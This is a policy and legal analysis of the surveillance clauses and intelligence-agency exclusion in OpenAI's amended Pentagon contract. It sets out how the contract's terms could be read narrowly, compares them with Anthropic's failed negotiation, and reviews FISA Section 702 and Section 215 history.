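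The amendment seems to have strengthened the contract's limits on surveillance. The lines OpenAI published on 2 March are clearly stronger on surveillance than those it published on 28 February, when it already had good reason to publish its strongest. However, a later definition or exception could weaken both clauses, and OpenAI has published neither the definitions nor the exceptions.

The new wording may also allow OpenAI to train a model to refuse lawful surveillance of Americans. According to thezvi, the Pentagon and Anthropic both believed that a contract allowing every legal use would make it unlawful for the company to build filters that refuse legal requests. thezvi does not vouch for that theory, but if it is correct, OpenAI needed a written prohibition before it could train a model this way, and the amendment provides one.

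### One request under both versions

Suppose a Pentagon analyst holds purchased location records for a million phones and asks the model to list the names and home addresses of Americans who attended a protest in Denver last Saturday. The model would identify the phones that were near the protest, find where each phone is at night, and match those addresses to names in a property file.

Under the February wording the analyst could probably go ahead. The request would have to be lawful, but the Defense Intelligence Agency has long held that it needs no warrant for location data it has bought. The rule on "private information" might not apply, because the Pentagon's manual treats anything for sale as publicly available. If the rule did apply, the analyst would need a foreign-intelligence purpose. A suspicion that a foreign government had paid some of the organisers might be enough. The manual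 also forbids gathering information on Americans solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, so the analyst could not make the request merely out of curiosity about the protesters' politics.

The remaining restriction was the ban on "unconstrained monitoring". Understanding AI's *The Pentagon's bombshell deal with OpenAI, explained* says most civil liberties groups would consider buying location data in bulk to be unconstrained monitoring. A Pentagon lawyer would reply that a search with a stated purpose has constraints, and would probably have the stronger argument. OpenAI could have objected, but little in the contract would have supported its objection.

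On a natural reading, the March wording prohibits the same request. The analyst asked for Americans, so their appearance on the list is intentional. Most English speakers would describe identifying the people in a crowd and finding their homes as surveillance. The broker's legal sale of the records is no defense, because the clause expressly covers purchased information. The suspicion about foreign money is also a weak defense, because the new ban, unlike the February rule, has no stated exception for foreign-intelligence purposes.

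Small changes to the request could change whether the contract allows it. If the analyst asked only how many phones were at the march, the model would identify nobody, and both the old and new wording would probably allow the request. If the analyst asked for foreign visitors and the answer included some Americans, the dispute would be about the word "intentionally".

The new clauses also restrict only what the Pentagon does with OpenAI's system. They mention "procurement" as one way of conducting surveillance with that system, but don't ban buying data in general. The analyst could still buy the records and write an ordinary database query to find the protesters' homes, or use a model from a company with no such clause. For a single protest, that might take a programmer a day or two. The restriction would matter more if the Pentagon wanted to do the same for every protest in the country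 and have a model summarise each person's life.

### Did the Pentagon grant OpenAI what it had refused Anthropic?

The amendment probably meets Anthropic's demand only in part, but nobody outside the talks can be sure because neither company's full contract is public. Outsiders know of the demand from press reports, court filings and a memo from Dario Amodei to his staff that The Information published on 4 March.

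Amodei wrote in the memo that, near the end of the talks, the Pentagon offered to accept Anthropic's terms if the company deleted a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"* quotes him calling this "the single line in the contract" that matched the scenario Anthropic feared most. He found the request "very suspicious". Amodei had an interest in telling the story this way, but it fits the New York Times account, in which the Pentagon refused to promise not to use the model on commercial data about Americans.

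As far as the leaked phrase shows, Anthropic wanted to prohibit the analysis of bulk data about Americans, whatever the Pentagon called it. OpenAI's clause covers much the same data but prohibits using it for tracking, surveillance or monitoring. Anthropic's phrase would probably have stopped the Pentagon from having a model study a million purchased phone histories to learn how people leave a city in an emergency. OpenAI's clause probably would not, because nobody would be deliberately tracking anyone in particular.

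The Pentagon wants commercial data for work of this general kind. Pirate Wires (2026), an online publication that interviewed Emil Michael on 5 March, reports that the department uses such data to fine-tune its AI systems and build better intelligence profiles, partly by learning how people generally behave. A clause that permitted this work would have been much easier for Michael to accept than one that stopped it.

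Another difference is that the new wording bans only intentional surveillance. It does not cover an accident that Anthropic said it feared, in which Claude, if the Pentagon used it for mass surveillance, might retrieve far more information than anyone had intended and so break civil-liberties laws. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes this fear in its *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), issued on 26 March in Anthropic's lawsuit over the government's sanctions.

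In other respects, OpenAI may have obtained more than Anthropic sought. Its clause protects individual Americans, whereas Anthropic's exception concerned mass surveillance. Anthropic was also willing to let the NSA use Claude on FISA material. EPIC, a privacy group, cites a New Yorker story suggesting that this included Section 702 data, which contains Americans' communications. OpenAI announced that the NSA would not use its models at all for now.

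People at OpenAI, Anthropic and the Pentagon all explained why OpenAI reached a deal and Anthropic did not, and none of them relied mainly on the contract's wording. OpenAI wrote on 28 February, before the amendment, that it did not know why Anthropic had failed to reach the same deal. According to thezvi, OpenAI believed antitrust law prevented it from comparing terms with a rival. Goldman reported that an OpenAI official told an all-hands meeting on 27 February that Anthropic's relationship with the Pentagon broke down because Amodei had offended its leaders, including with his blog posts. Amodei told his own staff that the administration disliked Anthropic because the company had not donated to Trump or given him "dictator-style praise", had supported AI regulation, and had actually kept to its red lines. A Pentagon official told Axios that the department was always open to reasonable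 discussion, "as we did with OpenAI", and that Anthropic had refused because of "personal vendettas".

In a post on X on 27 February, which he later deleted, Michael accused Anthropic of trying to keep government employees out of public databases and said Amodei wanted to "make new law", according to the Copyright Alliance's *Late Night Post Could Reflect AI's Ebbing Fortunes in the Administration*. He had already told Amodei by email that Anthropic's guardrails were "just not workable", according to The Next Web (2026). In the same correspondence, Amodei objected that an "all lawful uses" standard would not help because US law permits domestic surveillance.

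Michael also thought Anthropic was being hypocritical. "You guys buy databases, you guys scrape the internet at mass scale," he told Pirate Wires, "but I can't do that?" He added that mass surveillance was not the Pentagon's business, saying "we're not the FBI". The complaint about hypocrisy is partly fair, since AI companies do collect enormous amounts of personal information without asking. But Anthropic can't put anyone under investigation, and its data collection doesn't make it safer for the government to assemble profiles of citizens.

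That interview took place three days after OpenAI announced the clause on purchased data that Michael had negotiated, yet he was still indignant at the idea of a company restricting the Pentagon's use of such data. He may have objected only to Anthropic's version, or he may have thought OpenAI's clause didn't restrict very much.

His memo supporting the supply-chain designation presents the same puzzle. The court order quotes him as writing that the risk grew when Anthropic sought terms that would "constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law". If Carson was right that OpenAI's clause goes beyond current law, the Pentagon gave OpenAI the kind of term it had treated as a security risk when Anthropic asked for it. There is no inconsistency if the Pentagon thinks the clause merely restates the law.

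Hegseth had ordered in January that every Pentagon AI contract include "any lawful use" language, and OpenAI accepted it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic also ended up accepting all lawful uses, with two exceptions. OpenAI's amended contract looked rather similar, with a general permission and an exception for surveillance. But it presented the exception as "consistent with applicable laws" and as the Pentagon's own understanding, which let officials maintain that no company had dictated terms to them.

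Bullock could not see why the Pentagon would accept this language just after trying to "nuke" Anthropic for requesting something very similar. He wondered whether officials had cared little about the red lines and were lashing out at Anthropic's leaders. The court's order gives that theory some support, since the judge found it likely that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. But the finding was preliminary and concerned the sanctions, not the failed negotiations. The judge also accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose a supplier that would allow all lawful uses. Hostility to Anthropic can explain the blacklisting, but it does not show that the two surveillance clauses meant the same thing.

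Talks with Anthropic also resumed briefly after the amendment. On 4 March Michael wrote in an email, which Anthropic later filed in court, that "we are very close here" to agreeing on language. The next day he said on X that there was no active negotiation. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), which reported the email, cites a source familiar with Hegseth's thinking who said there was nothing to discuss unless Anthropic agreed to any lawful use. People at Anthropic or advising Amodei believed the two sides had been very close to a deal, but the article describes it as doubtful that OpenAI's exact wording would be enough.

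## Could the new wording still permit surveillance of Americans?

The March clauses probably forbid most of the surveillance that OpenAI's critics feared, but a Pentagon lawyer could get around them by reading several key words narrowly. In The Atlantic's *OpenAI Is Opening the Door to Government Spying* (2026), outside legal experts said the March text was meaningfully different from the February version and at least implied limits beyond existing law. But the article also found loose terms throughout the text, and OpenAI did not define them when the magazine asked.

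Brad Carson made the fullest case against the wording in a post that thezvi reproduces. He wrote as an "evil" Pentagon general counsel who wants to escape the clauses, and he answered "Maybe" when he asked himself whether the Pentagon would really read them that way.

### "Intentionally" and "deliberate"

The dispute over these words is about results that the Pentagon expects but does not seek. Few people object that the words excuse accidents. Jessica Tillipman, an associate dean at George Washington University's law school who specialises in government procurement, thought the March text was better but wrote that the government could "drive a truck through" the word "intentionally". Tillipman (2026) explained in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that if the contract doesn't define "domestic surveillance", the Pentagon can give the model a broad task and call any details about particular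 Americans in the answer incidental. Its compliance will then depend on how it described the task.

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote that the two words leave "a lot of wiggle room", and that the government would probably use it, judging by history. EFF, a digital rights group, made the same objection. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI told The Intercept that the word was a "get out of jail free card".

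Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI’s Deal With the Department of Defense*, cites US Special Operations Command's purchase of bulk location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If only one per cent of those users were American, the military obtained the movements of nearly a million Americans. It could have known this in advance and still denied that it was deliberately tracking any of them.

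The answer depends partly on what "intentionally" means in law. Jeremy Howard, an AI entrepreneur, shared an informal opinion from the head of a law firm, which thezvi also reproduces. American law commonly ranks states of mind from purpose to knowledge, recklessness and negligence, and courts often place "intentionally" between purpose and knowledge. A careless analyst would therefore not break the clause, but one who was certain that a task would profile Americans might, because tort law usually treats people as intending the results they know will follow. The published text does not specify which standard applies.

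OpenAI has a better reply for many ordinary cases, because "intentionally" seems to describe how the Pentagon uses the system rather than how it got the data. On that reading, an analyst who asks the model about an American by name acts intentionally, even if the records arrived by chance in a file about foreigners. But Congress used the same word in Section 702 of FISA, and that wording did not stop the government from searching for Americans.

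### Section 702 and later searches for Americans

Section 702 of FISA, which covers surveillance of foreigners abroad, forbids agencies to "intentionally target" anyone they know to be in the United States. It also forbids reverse targeting, which is picking a foreigner as a pretext for reading a particular American's messages.

An agency can obey both rules and still incidentally collect many Americans' messages. In 2011 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises Section 702 surveillance largely in secret, found that the NSA was acquiring more than 250 million internet communications a year under that section. The government has never published an estimate of how many belonged to Americans.

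That year the court also let the NSA search much of this collection using Americans' names, phone numbers and email addresses. Although an analyst could not have targeted the cousin in Houston, the analyst could now search the database for the cousin's email address and read the results without a warrant. According to Laperruque, the government has argued for over a decade that these searches are not surveillance because only the original targeting and collection count.

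The FBI ran far more of these searches than the NSA. It reported up to 3.4 million searches for Americans' information in the year to November 2021, though about 1.9 million came from one investigation of foreign hackers and the FBI's counting method inflated the total. But a court opinion the government released in 2023 described improper searches for people arrested during the 2020 racial-justice protests and for 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. After the FBI tightened its rules, the number of searches fell to about 57,000 in 2023.

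In 2019 the federal appeals court in New York upheld incidental collection but ruled that searching the stored messages raises a separate Fourth Amendment question. The case went back to a trial judge, who decided in a ruling released in January 2025 that the government had needed a warrant to search for the defendant's communications, though she let prosecutors keep the evidence. In April 2024 a proposal to require warrants for such searches failed in the House on a 212–212 tie, and Congress renewed Section 702 for two years with new limits on the FBI.

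The authority has lapsed, but collection continues. The surveillance court renewed its approval for another year in March 2026 (Nextgov, *House passes 45-day FISA extension after senators secure declassification deal*, 2026). The House passed a 45-day extension of the authority in April, but an attempt to extend it again failed in June with opposition from both parties (ABC News, *A key US government surveillance program is set to expire*, 2026). The law allows collection to continue until the court's approval expires, so companies must still hand over messages (McDaniel, *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*, 2026).

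Congress had not renewed the law by late November. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) describes a plan to attach a renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Democratic majority, which would probably reform the programme, takes its seats. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) names senior Democrats Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner among those pushing for a quick renewal.

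The parallel with OpenAI's contract is close but inexact, because Section 702 uses "intentionally" to limit whom an agency may target when it collects messages, while the contract uses it to limit what the Pentagon may do with a model. Searching for an American by name would be intentional, so a Pentagon lawyer defending such a search would do better to argue that it is not surveillance.

### "Tracking, surveillance, or monitoring"

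Carson imagines a lawyer arguing that the clause lets a model study purchased location or browsing records. The clause mentions FISA, whose technical definition of surveillance mostly concerns using a device to acquire the contents of communications. Under that definition, studying purchased records isn't surveillance, because nobody intercepts anything. Carson told The Intercept he doubted that the Pentagon would use the word "surveillance" even for intelligence dossiers on private citizens that OpenAI's model compiled from federal and commercial databases.

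This argument is weaker than it looks for purchased data. FISA defines "electronic surveillance", while the contract uses "surveillance" alone. More importantly, the March text lists the "use" of commercially acquired information among the ways its ban can be broken. If analysing purchased records could never count as surveillance, tracking or monitoring, the word "use" would have almost no effect, and courts generally avoid reading a contract in a way that leaves part of it without effect.

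The argument is stronger for information that the government did not buy. The clauses don't mention tax returns, federal personnel files or intercepted messages, which can reveal as much about someone as location records. Alan Rozenshtein, a University of Minnesota law professor who used to work in the Justice Department's National Security Division, told The Atlantic that the law allows "a ton of stuff" that ordinary people would call automated mass surveillance. If the Pentagon used a model to analyze files it already held, it could argue, as the government has about Section 702, that any surveillance ended when it collected the data.

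Critics have good reason to worry about official vocabulary. Mike Masnick, who edits the technology-policy site Techdirt, wrote there that OpenAI had "effectively adopted the intelligence community's dictionary". He was writing about the February paragraph and its reference to Executive Order 12333, which the March clauses don't repeat, so his argument doesn't fully apply to them. But the February paragraph presumably remains in the contract, and his examples concern words that appear in both texts.

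In the best-known example, Senator Ron Wyden asked James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, at a Senate hearing in March 2013 whether the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. Clapper answered "No, sir" and then "Not wittingly." A few months later, leaked documents showed that the agency was collecting phone records on nearly everyone in the country. Clapper said in an interview that, to him, collecting someone's data meant taking a book off a library shelf and reading it. He later apologised to the Senate Intelligence Committee and called his answer "clearly erroneous".

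The library comparison had some basis in the Pentagon's rules at the time. Under a 1982 regulation, an intelligence agency had not "collected" electronic data until it had processed the data into a form that someone could understand. Under that rule and the government's position on searches, an agency could store data without "collecting" it and then search it without conducting surveillance. The Pentagon dropped that definition in 2016, and its manual now treats information as collected when an agency receives it. Official definitions can therefore become stricter too, but the Pentagon can change its manual without asking OpenAI.

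### Testing the mosque query

Carson tests the wording by imagining an analyst who asks the model which people went to a mosque in Tulsa and booked a trip to New York. His imaginary lawyer calls this a "static" query, arguing that it isn't tracking because it names no target, and isn't monitoring because the analyst asks only once.

To answer, the model must find the phones that were at the mosque, identify their owners, and look for those people in travel or card-purchase records. Carson's argument is weakest when the model identifies the owners. As with the Denver protest, the model would usually have to follow each phone home to find its owner, and most people would call that tracking, even if it takes a second and uses last month's data. The query starts without a target, but that does not help the Pentagon much, because the analyst runs it to get names.

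The argument is stronger if the data already includes names, perhaps because an app required users to register. The model would then only compare two lists. But the analyst would still have used purchased personal information to single out Americans by where they worship and plan to travel, which fits the ordinary meaning of surveillance fairly well. If the analyst repeated the query after every Friday prayer, it would be hard to deny that the Pentagon was monitoring the mosque.

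A court would therefore probably decide that the clauses forbid the mosque query, although Carson's argument is reasonable enough for the Pentagon to act on until a court rules. His other example, asking who in Tulsa had a Samsung phone around 41st Street on 2 March, is harder to judge. The query covers one place on one day, and if it returns a list of advertising IDs without names, the Pentagon could plausibly say that it had not watched anybody.

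Laperruque raises cases the military is more likely to face in practice. It might want to follow travel patterns in the "National Defense Areas" that now cover long stretches of the border, profile people who visit certain websites, or assess threats before sending troops to an American city. He wonders whether inferring where someone has been would count as tracking while giving that person a social score would not. Scoring seems the least clearly prohibited of these uses, because a model could score people from records unrelated to their movements, and the contract has no separate ban on profiling.

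### "Consistent with applicable laws"

A narrow reading of this opening phrase would make the ban apply only as far as the law does. The Pentagon could then carry out any surveillance the law allows, as it already could under the February text. Howard's lawyer read the phrase roughly this way and concluded that the new language adds little. EFF objected that the government has long interpreted the applicable laws to permit mass surveillance.

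Tillipman finds the phrase ambiguous on its face, because it could either limit the ban or reinforce it. She leans towards the limiting reading because the rest of the published text ties each restriction to legal authorities that the Pentagon interprets. Anthropic reportedly wanted prohibitions that it could enforce itself. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Atlantic that naming particular statutes in the contract does not change the agreed ban on domestic surveillance.

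OpenAI's argument fits the contract's wording better. The contract already limited the Pentagon to lawful uses, so a new clause that banned only illegal surveillance would add nothing. The March text also forbids surveillance using purchased data, which the Pentagon believes it may lawfully buy and analyse, so the ban can hardly be limited to what the law already prohibits. But Tillipman's point about who interprets the law still matters, because agencies sometimes interpret it in secret.

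A striking case involved the word "relevant". Section 215 of the 2001 Patriot Act let the FBI ask the surveillance court to order a business to hand over records. In March 2006 Congress added a requirement that the FBI show reasonable grounds to believe the records were relevant to an authorised investigation. The Justice Department presented this as a safeguard. Two months later it persuaded the court to approve the bulk collection of Americans' phone records. It argued that all the records were relevant because some would turn out to matter, and analysts could not find those without the rest.

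Phone companies then gave the NSA records of which numbers called each other, when and for how long, but not of what anyone said. In 2012 the agency held records on virtually everyone in the country, but began its searches from fewer than 300 phone numbers. *All Lawful Use*, an essay by anonymous readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, traces the programme to President George W. Bush's claim that he could authorise such collection himself. Some Justice Department officials had threatened to resign over that earlier version of the programme.

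The public did not learn how the court had read "relevant" until June 2013, after Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, leaked one of its orders. In January 2014 an independent federal privacy board reported that it had found no counterterrorism investigation in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In May 2015 the federal appeals court in New York ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the programme and called the government's idea of relevance "unprecedented and unwarranted". The next month Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which ended bulk collection under Section 215 and required agencies to ask for records linked to a specific term, such as a phone number.

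Even under the narrower law, the NSA received about 434 million call records in 2018 from orders that covered 11 targets, partly because it could also obtain the records of everyone those targets had contacted. It shut down the replacement programme in 2019, and Section 215 expired in March 2020.

For seven years, the "applicable law" on phone records included an interpretation that only a small group of officials could read and that an appeals court later rejected. The law on purchased data could now include a similar secret interpretation. Laperruque points out that the executive branch has never published its reasons for thinking the purchases comply with the Fourth Amendment, and that no independent court has reviewed them. OpenAI's lawyers may understand the statutes and still not know how the Pentagon applies them.

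### "The Department understands"

Carson's hypothetical lawyer would also point to the phrase "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit". The lawyer would argue that a drafter who wanted a firm rule would have written "This limitation prohibits", so the longer phrase must mean something weaker. A critic might add that the Pentagon could change its understanding later.

This is probably the weakest of the narrow readings. Under ordinary American contract law, if both sides gave a term the same meaning when they agreed to it, a court applies that meaning. The Pentagon would have trouble disowning an understanding it had put in the contract. Howard's lawyer thought the phrase "doesn't do much lifting" but accepted that it might help a court decide what the parties meant.

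Under the new wording, the Pentagon understands the ban to cover "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring", but it could still interpret each of those words narrowly. Rozenshtein told The Intercept that OpenAI and the Pentagon might understand the contract differently, which he called "a bad position to be in".

### "Personal or identifiable information"

Data brokers often describe their files as anonymous because they replace names with advertising IDs. The Atlantic warned that officials might therefore decide that much commercial data is neither personal nor identifiable. The same problem arises with metadata, such as the internet traffic records the NSA has bought, and with intelligence files in which analysts have masked an American's name but can restore it with permission.

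The plain meaning of "identifiable" favours the broader reading, since information can be identifiable before anyone has identified the person. The White House budget office's definition of personally identifiable information for federal agencies covers anything that can distinguish or trace someone's identity, alone or combined with other information linked to that person. A year of phone location data meets that definition.

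AI also makes it harder to defend the claim that data is anonymous. In *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), Boaz Barak of OpenAI cites research showing that language models can identify people in supposedly anonymous text at large scale. A Pentagon lawyer would have to argue that a file is anonymous even though the tool receiving it can identify the people in it.

Even under the narrow reading, the amendment would prohibit more than critics suggest. The clause introduces purchased information with the word "including", so using such information is only one example of how the Pentagon might break the ban. The general ban on domestic surveillance would still apply if an analyst used anonymous traffic records to watch a particular American.

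### "U.S. persons and nationals"

The narrow reading is also the natural one here, so the clauses probably leave out foreign students, temporary workers and undocumented immigrants, who are neither U.S. persons under FISA nor nationals. Well over ten million such people live in the country. OpenAI did not answer when The Atlantic asked whether the contract protected undocumented immigrants and people without permanent residence.

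OpenAI and the Pentagon used a term from surveillance statutes to say whom the ban protects, and a court would probably give that term its statutory meaning. The best argument against this reading is that the clause mentions the Fourth Amendment, which protects many foreigners living in the United States.

The Pentagon's 2016 manual on intelligence activities partly narrows the gap by requiring intelligence staff to treat a person in the United States as a U.S. person unless they have specific information to the contrary. If they applied the same rule when using OpenAI's model, they would have to treat an unknown phone in Ohio as belonging to a U.S. person. The protection would end once they learned that the owner was a student on a visa, and it would not help if the analyst had specifically asked for visa holders.

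### Why lawyers will not judge the contract from excerpts

Lawyers on both sides of this argument qualify their opinions by saying they would need to read the whole contract. A definition on page 3 can change the meaning of a ban on page 10, and another section can suspend the ban in an emergency or determine which clause prevails when two conflict. Asked how often later clauses undermine earlier ones in contracts like this, Rozenshtein replied, "Oh all the time," though he said they usually weaken a clause through definitions or limits on remedies without cancelling it. He advised reading the contract from beginning to end to make sure it contains no hidden problems.

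The type of contract matters too. Tillipman noted that OpenAI had not said whether its deal was an other transaction agreement, an ordinary procurement contract or something else. The parties to an other transaction agreement can write most of their own rules for settling disputes, so even a clear ban might be hard to enforce. The Pentagon later released records, but they were too heavily redacted to settle which type it was (The Intercept, 2026).

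Barak thought critics were focusing too much on "legalese". He argued that a contract mainly records what each side thinks the models will and won't do, and that the real test would be the safeguards OpenAI built and how well it could monitor them. Jeremy Lewin, a senior State Department official, told The Atlantic that the government would honour the contract as written and had never sought to use AI for mass domestic surveillance. Barak is right that a good clause does little without monitoring, but a contract is most useful when the two sides no longer agree on what the models will and won't do. Lewin's promise to honour the text "as written" also makes its undefined words more important.

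### Definitions that would close the gaps

Critics did not think that every problem had an easy answer, but some of their proposals would have needed only a few more sentences. They wanted the contract to define:

- "surveillance", so that it clearly covers searching and analysing data the government already has, including data it bought;
- "tracking" and "monitoring", to settle whether a large number of separate queries counts or only repeated observation of the same people;
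- "personal or identifiable information", to settle whether it includes metadata, masked names and supposedly anonymous data that a model could easily identify;
- "intentional" and "deliberate", so that they do not excuse broad collection or analysis that predictably includes Americans;
- "U.S. persons", to settle whether the term follows FISA or the wider protection of the Fourth Amendment.

They also proposed replacing "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" with a direct prohibition. Tillipman suggested two ways to address the word "intentionally". The contract could define domestic surveillance to include incidental results that the Pentagon should have foreseen, or it could require special handling whenever the model produces information about particular Americans. That might mean logging the result and having a person review it before an analyst could use it.

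Clearer definitions would help OpenAI even if the Pentagon acted in good faith. The company says it could terminate the contract over a violation, but doing so would be very risky if its lawyers thought a court might side with the Pentagon on what "surveillance" means.

The definition of "surveillance" would probably have been the hardest term to negotiate. If the definition had expressly covered the analysis of lawfully purchased data, the Pentagon could no longer have described the clause as a restatement of existing law. The Pentagon would have had to accept openly that a company could forbid a lawful use of its software, days after punishing Anthropic for insisting on the same thing.

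## Which intelligence agencies are excluded, and on what terms?

The agency exclusion avoids much of the argument over the word "surveillance" because it depends on who uses the model rather than how they use it. If the NSA has no access to OpenAI's services, nobody has to decide whether searching the agency's databases counts as surveillance. What the Pentagon agreed to is less clear, because OpenAI and its executives described the exclusion in three slightly different ways and the company published no contract language for it.

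### What OpenAI announced

Altman wrote on X on 2 March that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, "for example, the NSA", would not use OpenAI's services. According to The Intercept, he added that any services to them would require "a follow-on modification to our contract". OpenAI's update used almost the same words but said such services would require "a new agreement".

Katrina Mulligan gave the fullest version. According to Nolan, she said that the Pentagon's "Defense Intelligence Components" could not use the services under this agreement, and that any use by them would need a separate contract modification. She named three of them:

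- the NSA;
- the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and makes maps;
- the Defense Intelligence Agency, which studies foreign armed forces and has bought Americans' phone locations.

A modification changes an existing contract. OpenAI and the Pentagon could add the NSA as a user in a page or two, and the other terms, including the March surveillance clauses, would still apply unless the two sides changed them too. A new agreement would be a separate contract with its own terms. It might have stronger safeguards than the first, or it might leave out the surveillance clauses. It would probably also take longer to negotiate, which would give employees and Congress more time to object.

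OpenAI may not have intended any difference between an agreement and a modification, since people often call any new deal an agreement. The contract more likely requires a modification, because Altman and Mulligan both used that term. Either way, OpenAI would presumably have to consent. Some federal contracts let the government make limited changes on its own, but adding a whole class of users that OpenAI has publicly ruled out would be a large change to make without its consent.

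The exclusion may also predate the amendment. thezvi notes that Mulligan had explicitly said the deal left out the NSA, and that many people doubted it. She also assured Noam Brown over the weekend that the contract did not cover Title 50 work. The word "affirmed" in Monday's statements is consistent with an earlier exclusion, because people usually affirm something they have already said.

The weekend version's limit depends on the legal authority for the work, while the Monday version's depends on which organisation does it. Nolan's article of 2 March implies that a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst supporting troops under Title 10 could have used the model under the weekend version. The same analyst could not use it under the Monday version. An Army intelligence unit working under Title 50 might be barred by the weekend version but allowed by the Monday version. If the contract has both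 limits, few intelligence analysts could use the model. It is unclear whether the Title 50 limit still applies, because OpenAI's announcement did not mention it.

### A pause that OpenAI can lift

Every version of the announcement included a way to end the exclusion, and OpenAI staff described it as temporary. Boaz Barak wrote in *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* that the company would not work with the Pentagon's intelligence agencies "for the time being". Brown wrote that OpenAI would withhold deployment to them "so that there's time to address potential surveillance loopholes through the democratic process" (quoted in Padmanabhan, 2026, *OpenAI to amend Pentagon AI deal to bar domestic surveillance*). On Tuesday Mulligan told someone on X that she "would want to work with NSA if the right safeguards were in place", but she did not explain which safeguards she meant.

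These three people gave different reasons for waiting, which imply different conditions for ending the wait. Brown wanted the public, through its representatives, to settle what the law should allow. If OpenAI followed his reasoning, the pause would last until Congress acted on purchased data, which it had already failed to do in 2024. Barak's reason was mostly practical. He wrote that the intelligence agencies have the most sensitive work, so it makes sense to begin with easier cases and learn from them. OpenAI could decide by itself when it had learned enough. It could also decide whether Mulligan's safeguards were in place, unless the Pentagon objected to them.

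Barak also welcomed the delay because he was uneasy that the contract did not rule out mass surveillance of people in other countries. The March clauses protect only U.S. persons and nationals. He thought keeping the models away from the agencies that do most of that surveillance "somewhat mitigates" the problem. The exclusion may be the only part of the March announcement that helps foreigners abroad, and it would protect them only until the pause ended.

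OpenAI has not published a minimum length for the pause or a test for ending it. Barak wrote that the company's leaders had committed to announcing any change publicly. This commitment is useful because a change to a classified contract could otherwise go unnoticed for years. But Barak described it in a personal post that he said did not represent OpenAI, and it does not appear in the company's update. The government might also restrict what OpenAI could announce about work for the NSA.

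OpenAI has since set out principles for national security partnerships, in which it promises a set process for considering national security and law enforcement opportunities, with recommendations that build up precedent. The principles rule out mass domestic surveillance and uses that evade legal obligations or oversight. They apply to uses rather than customers, so a proposal to help the NSA translate foreign military messages could pass.

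Jake Laperruque called the exclusion a meaningful restriction and thought the most important question was whether OpenAI was committed to it as a continuing policy or would give it up later. The statements from Barak, Brown and Mulligan mostly answer that question. OpenAI wanted to delay working with these agencies, and at least one senior executive hoped to work with them eventually.

### Which organisations it covers

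The Pentagon has four large intelligence agencies, but a great deal of military intelligence work happens elsewhere, inside the armed services and the combatant commands. (A combatant command is a joint headquarters that runs operations in a region, such as the Middle East, or for a function, such as cyber warfare.) On the public statements, coverage looks like this:

- The NSA, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency: excluded.
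- The National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates spy satellites: excluded on any ordinary reading of "intelligence agencies", though Altman and Mulligan did not name it.
- The intelligence branches of the Army, Navy, Air Force, Marine Corps and Space Force: unclear.
- The intelligence staffs of the combatant commands: unclear.
- US Cyber Command: unclear, but probably not excluded.
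- The CIA, the FBI and other agencies outside the Pentagon: not addressed.

The unclear entries depend on whether the contract uses Altman's wording or Mulligan's. Few people would call the intelligence section of an Army headquarters an "agency", but Mulligan's term, "Defense Intelligence Component", has a broader official meaning. The Pentagon's 2016 manual on intelligence activities defines it to include the intelligence elements of the armed services and the senior intelligence staffs at the combatant commands, as well as the four large agencies. *DoD Directive 5240.01* (2024) keeps that definition. If the contract uses the term in this sense, the exclusion is much broader than the headlines about the NSA suggested.

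A version of the contract dated 27 February, which The Intercept later obtained, allows OpenAI's engineers to work at the combatant commands. Under the broad definition, an engineer there could help the operations staff plan a mission but not help the intelligence staff. The Pentagon might accept that for a few months, but the arrangement would be awkward over a longer period because planners and intelligence analysts work together constantly.

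OpenAI's contract is with the Pentagon, so agencies outside it, such as the CIA and FBI, would need their own arrangements to buy the company's services. Barak wrote that the deal had nothing to do with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security or Immigration and Customs Enforcement, but that statement covers only this contract. The March announcement doesn't commit OpenAI to refusing those agencies if they approach it separately, and the two surveillance clauses wouldn't automatically apply to any contract it signed with them.

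Excluding whole agencies also rules out some work that has little to do with spying. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supports disaster relief and produces navigation safety information for ships and aircraft. The NSA helps protect government networks from foreign hackers. On a plain reading, neither could use OpenAI's services under this contract even for those jobs. OpenAI probably accepted this because an exclusion by agency is easy to check, while an exclusion for surveillance alone would have brought back the arguments about definitions.

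### Whether another office could use the model for them

An excluded agency might still benefit from the model if someone else used it. Laperruque asks how accessible the system would be in a joint task force that includes intelligence personnel. He also asks whether anything would stop an intelligence agency from getting another part of the Pentagon to run a task for it.

The 2024 directive closes part of this gap. It allows only Defense Intelligence Components to conduct intelligence activities, unless the defence secretary, the Pentagon's under secretary for intelligence or the head of one of those components specifically authorises another office. It also forbids the components to ask outsiders for intelligence work that breaks the Pentagon's procedures. An NSA analyst therefore can't ask a logistics office to profile a list of people without that authorisation. But the head of the NSA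 can give it, and the rule against improper requests doesn't cover lawful ones. The Pentagon wrote these rules to control intelligence work, and they don't enforce a supplier's limits on its software.

The excluded agencies also routinely share information with others. The directive describes defence intelligence as something the Pentagon provides to commanders and troops for planning and operations. For example, the NSA might intercept messages about a militia in Syria and send a report to the regional command, where a planner pastes it into OpenAI's model and asks for a summary. The planner has probably complied with the exclusion because the NSA has not used the service, but the model has still processed the NSA's intelligence.

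Most people would see nothing wrong with that example. It would be more worrying if the NSA sent the planner a large file of intercepted messages, including Americans' messages, and the planner asked the model to search it. The March surveillance clauses would still apply to the planner, but it would also still be unclear whether searching existing data counts as surveillance. As OpenAI has described it, the exclusion reduces the number of people who can ask the model to do this, but it doesn't keep the data away from the model.

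### Is the exclusion in the contract?

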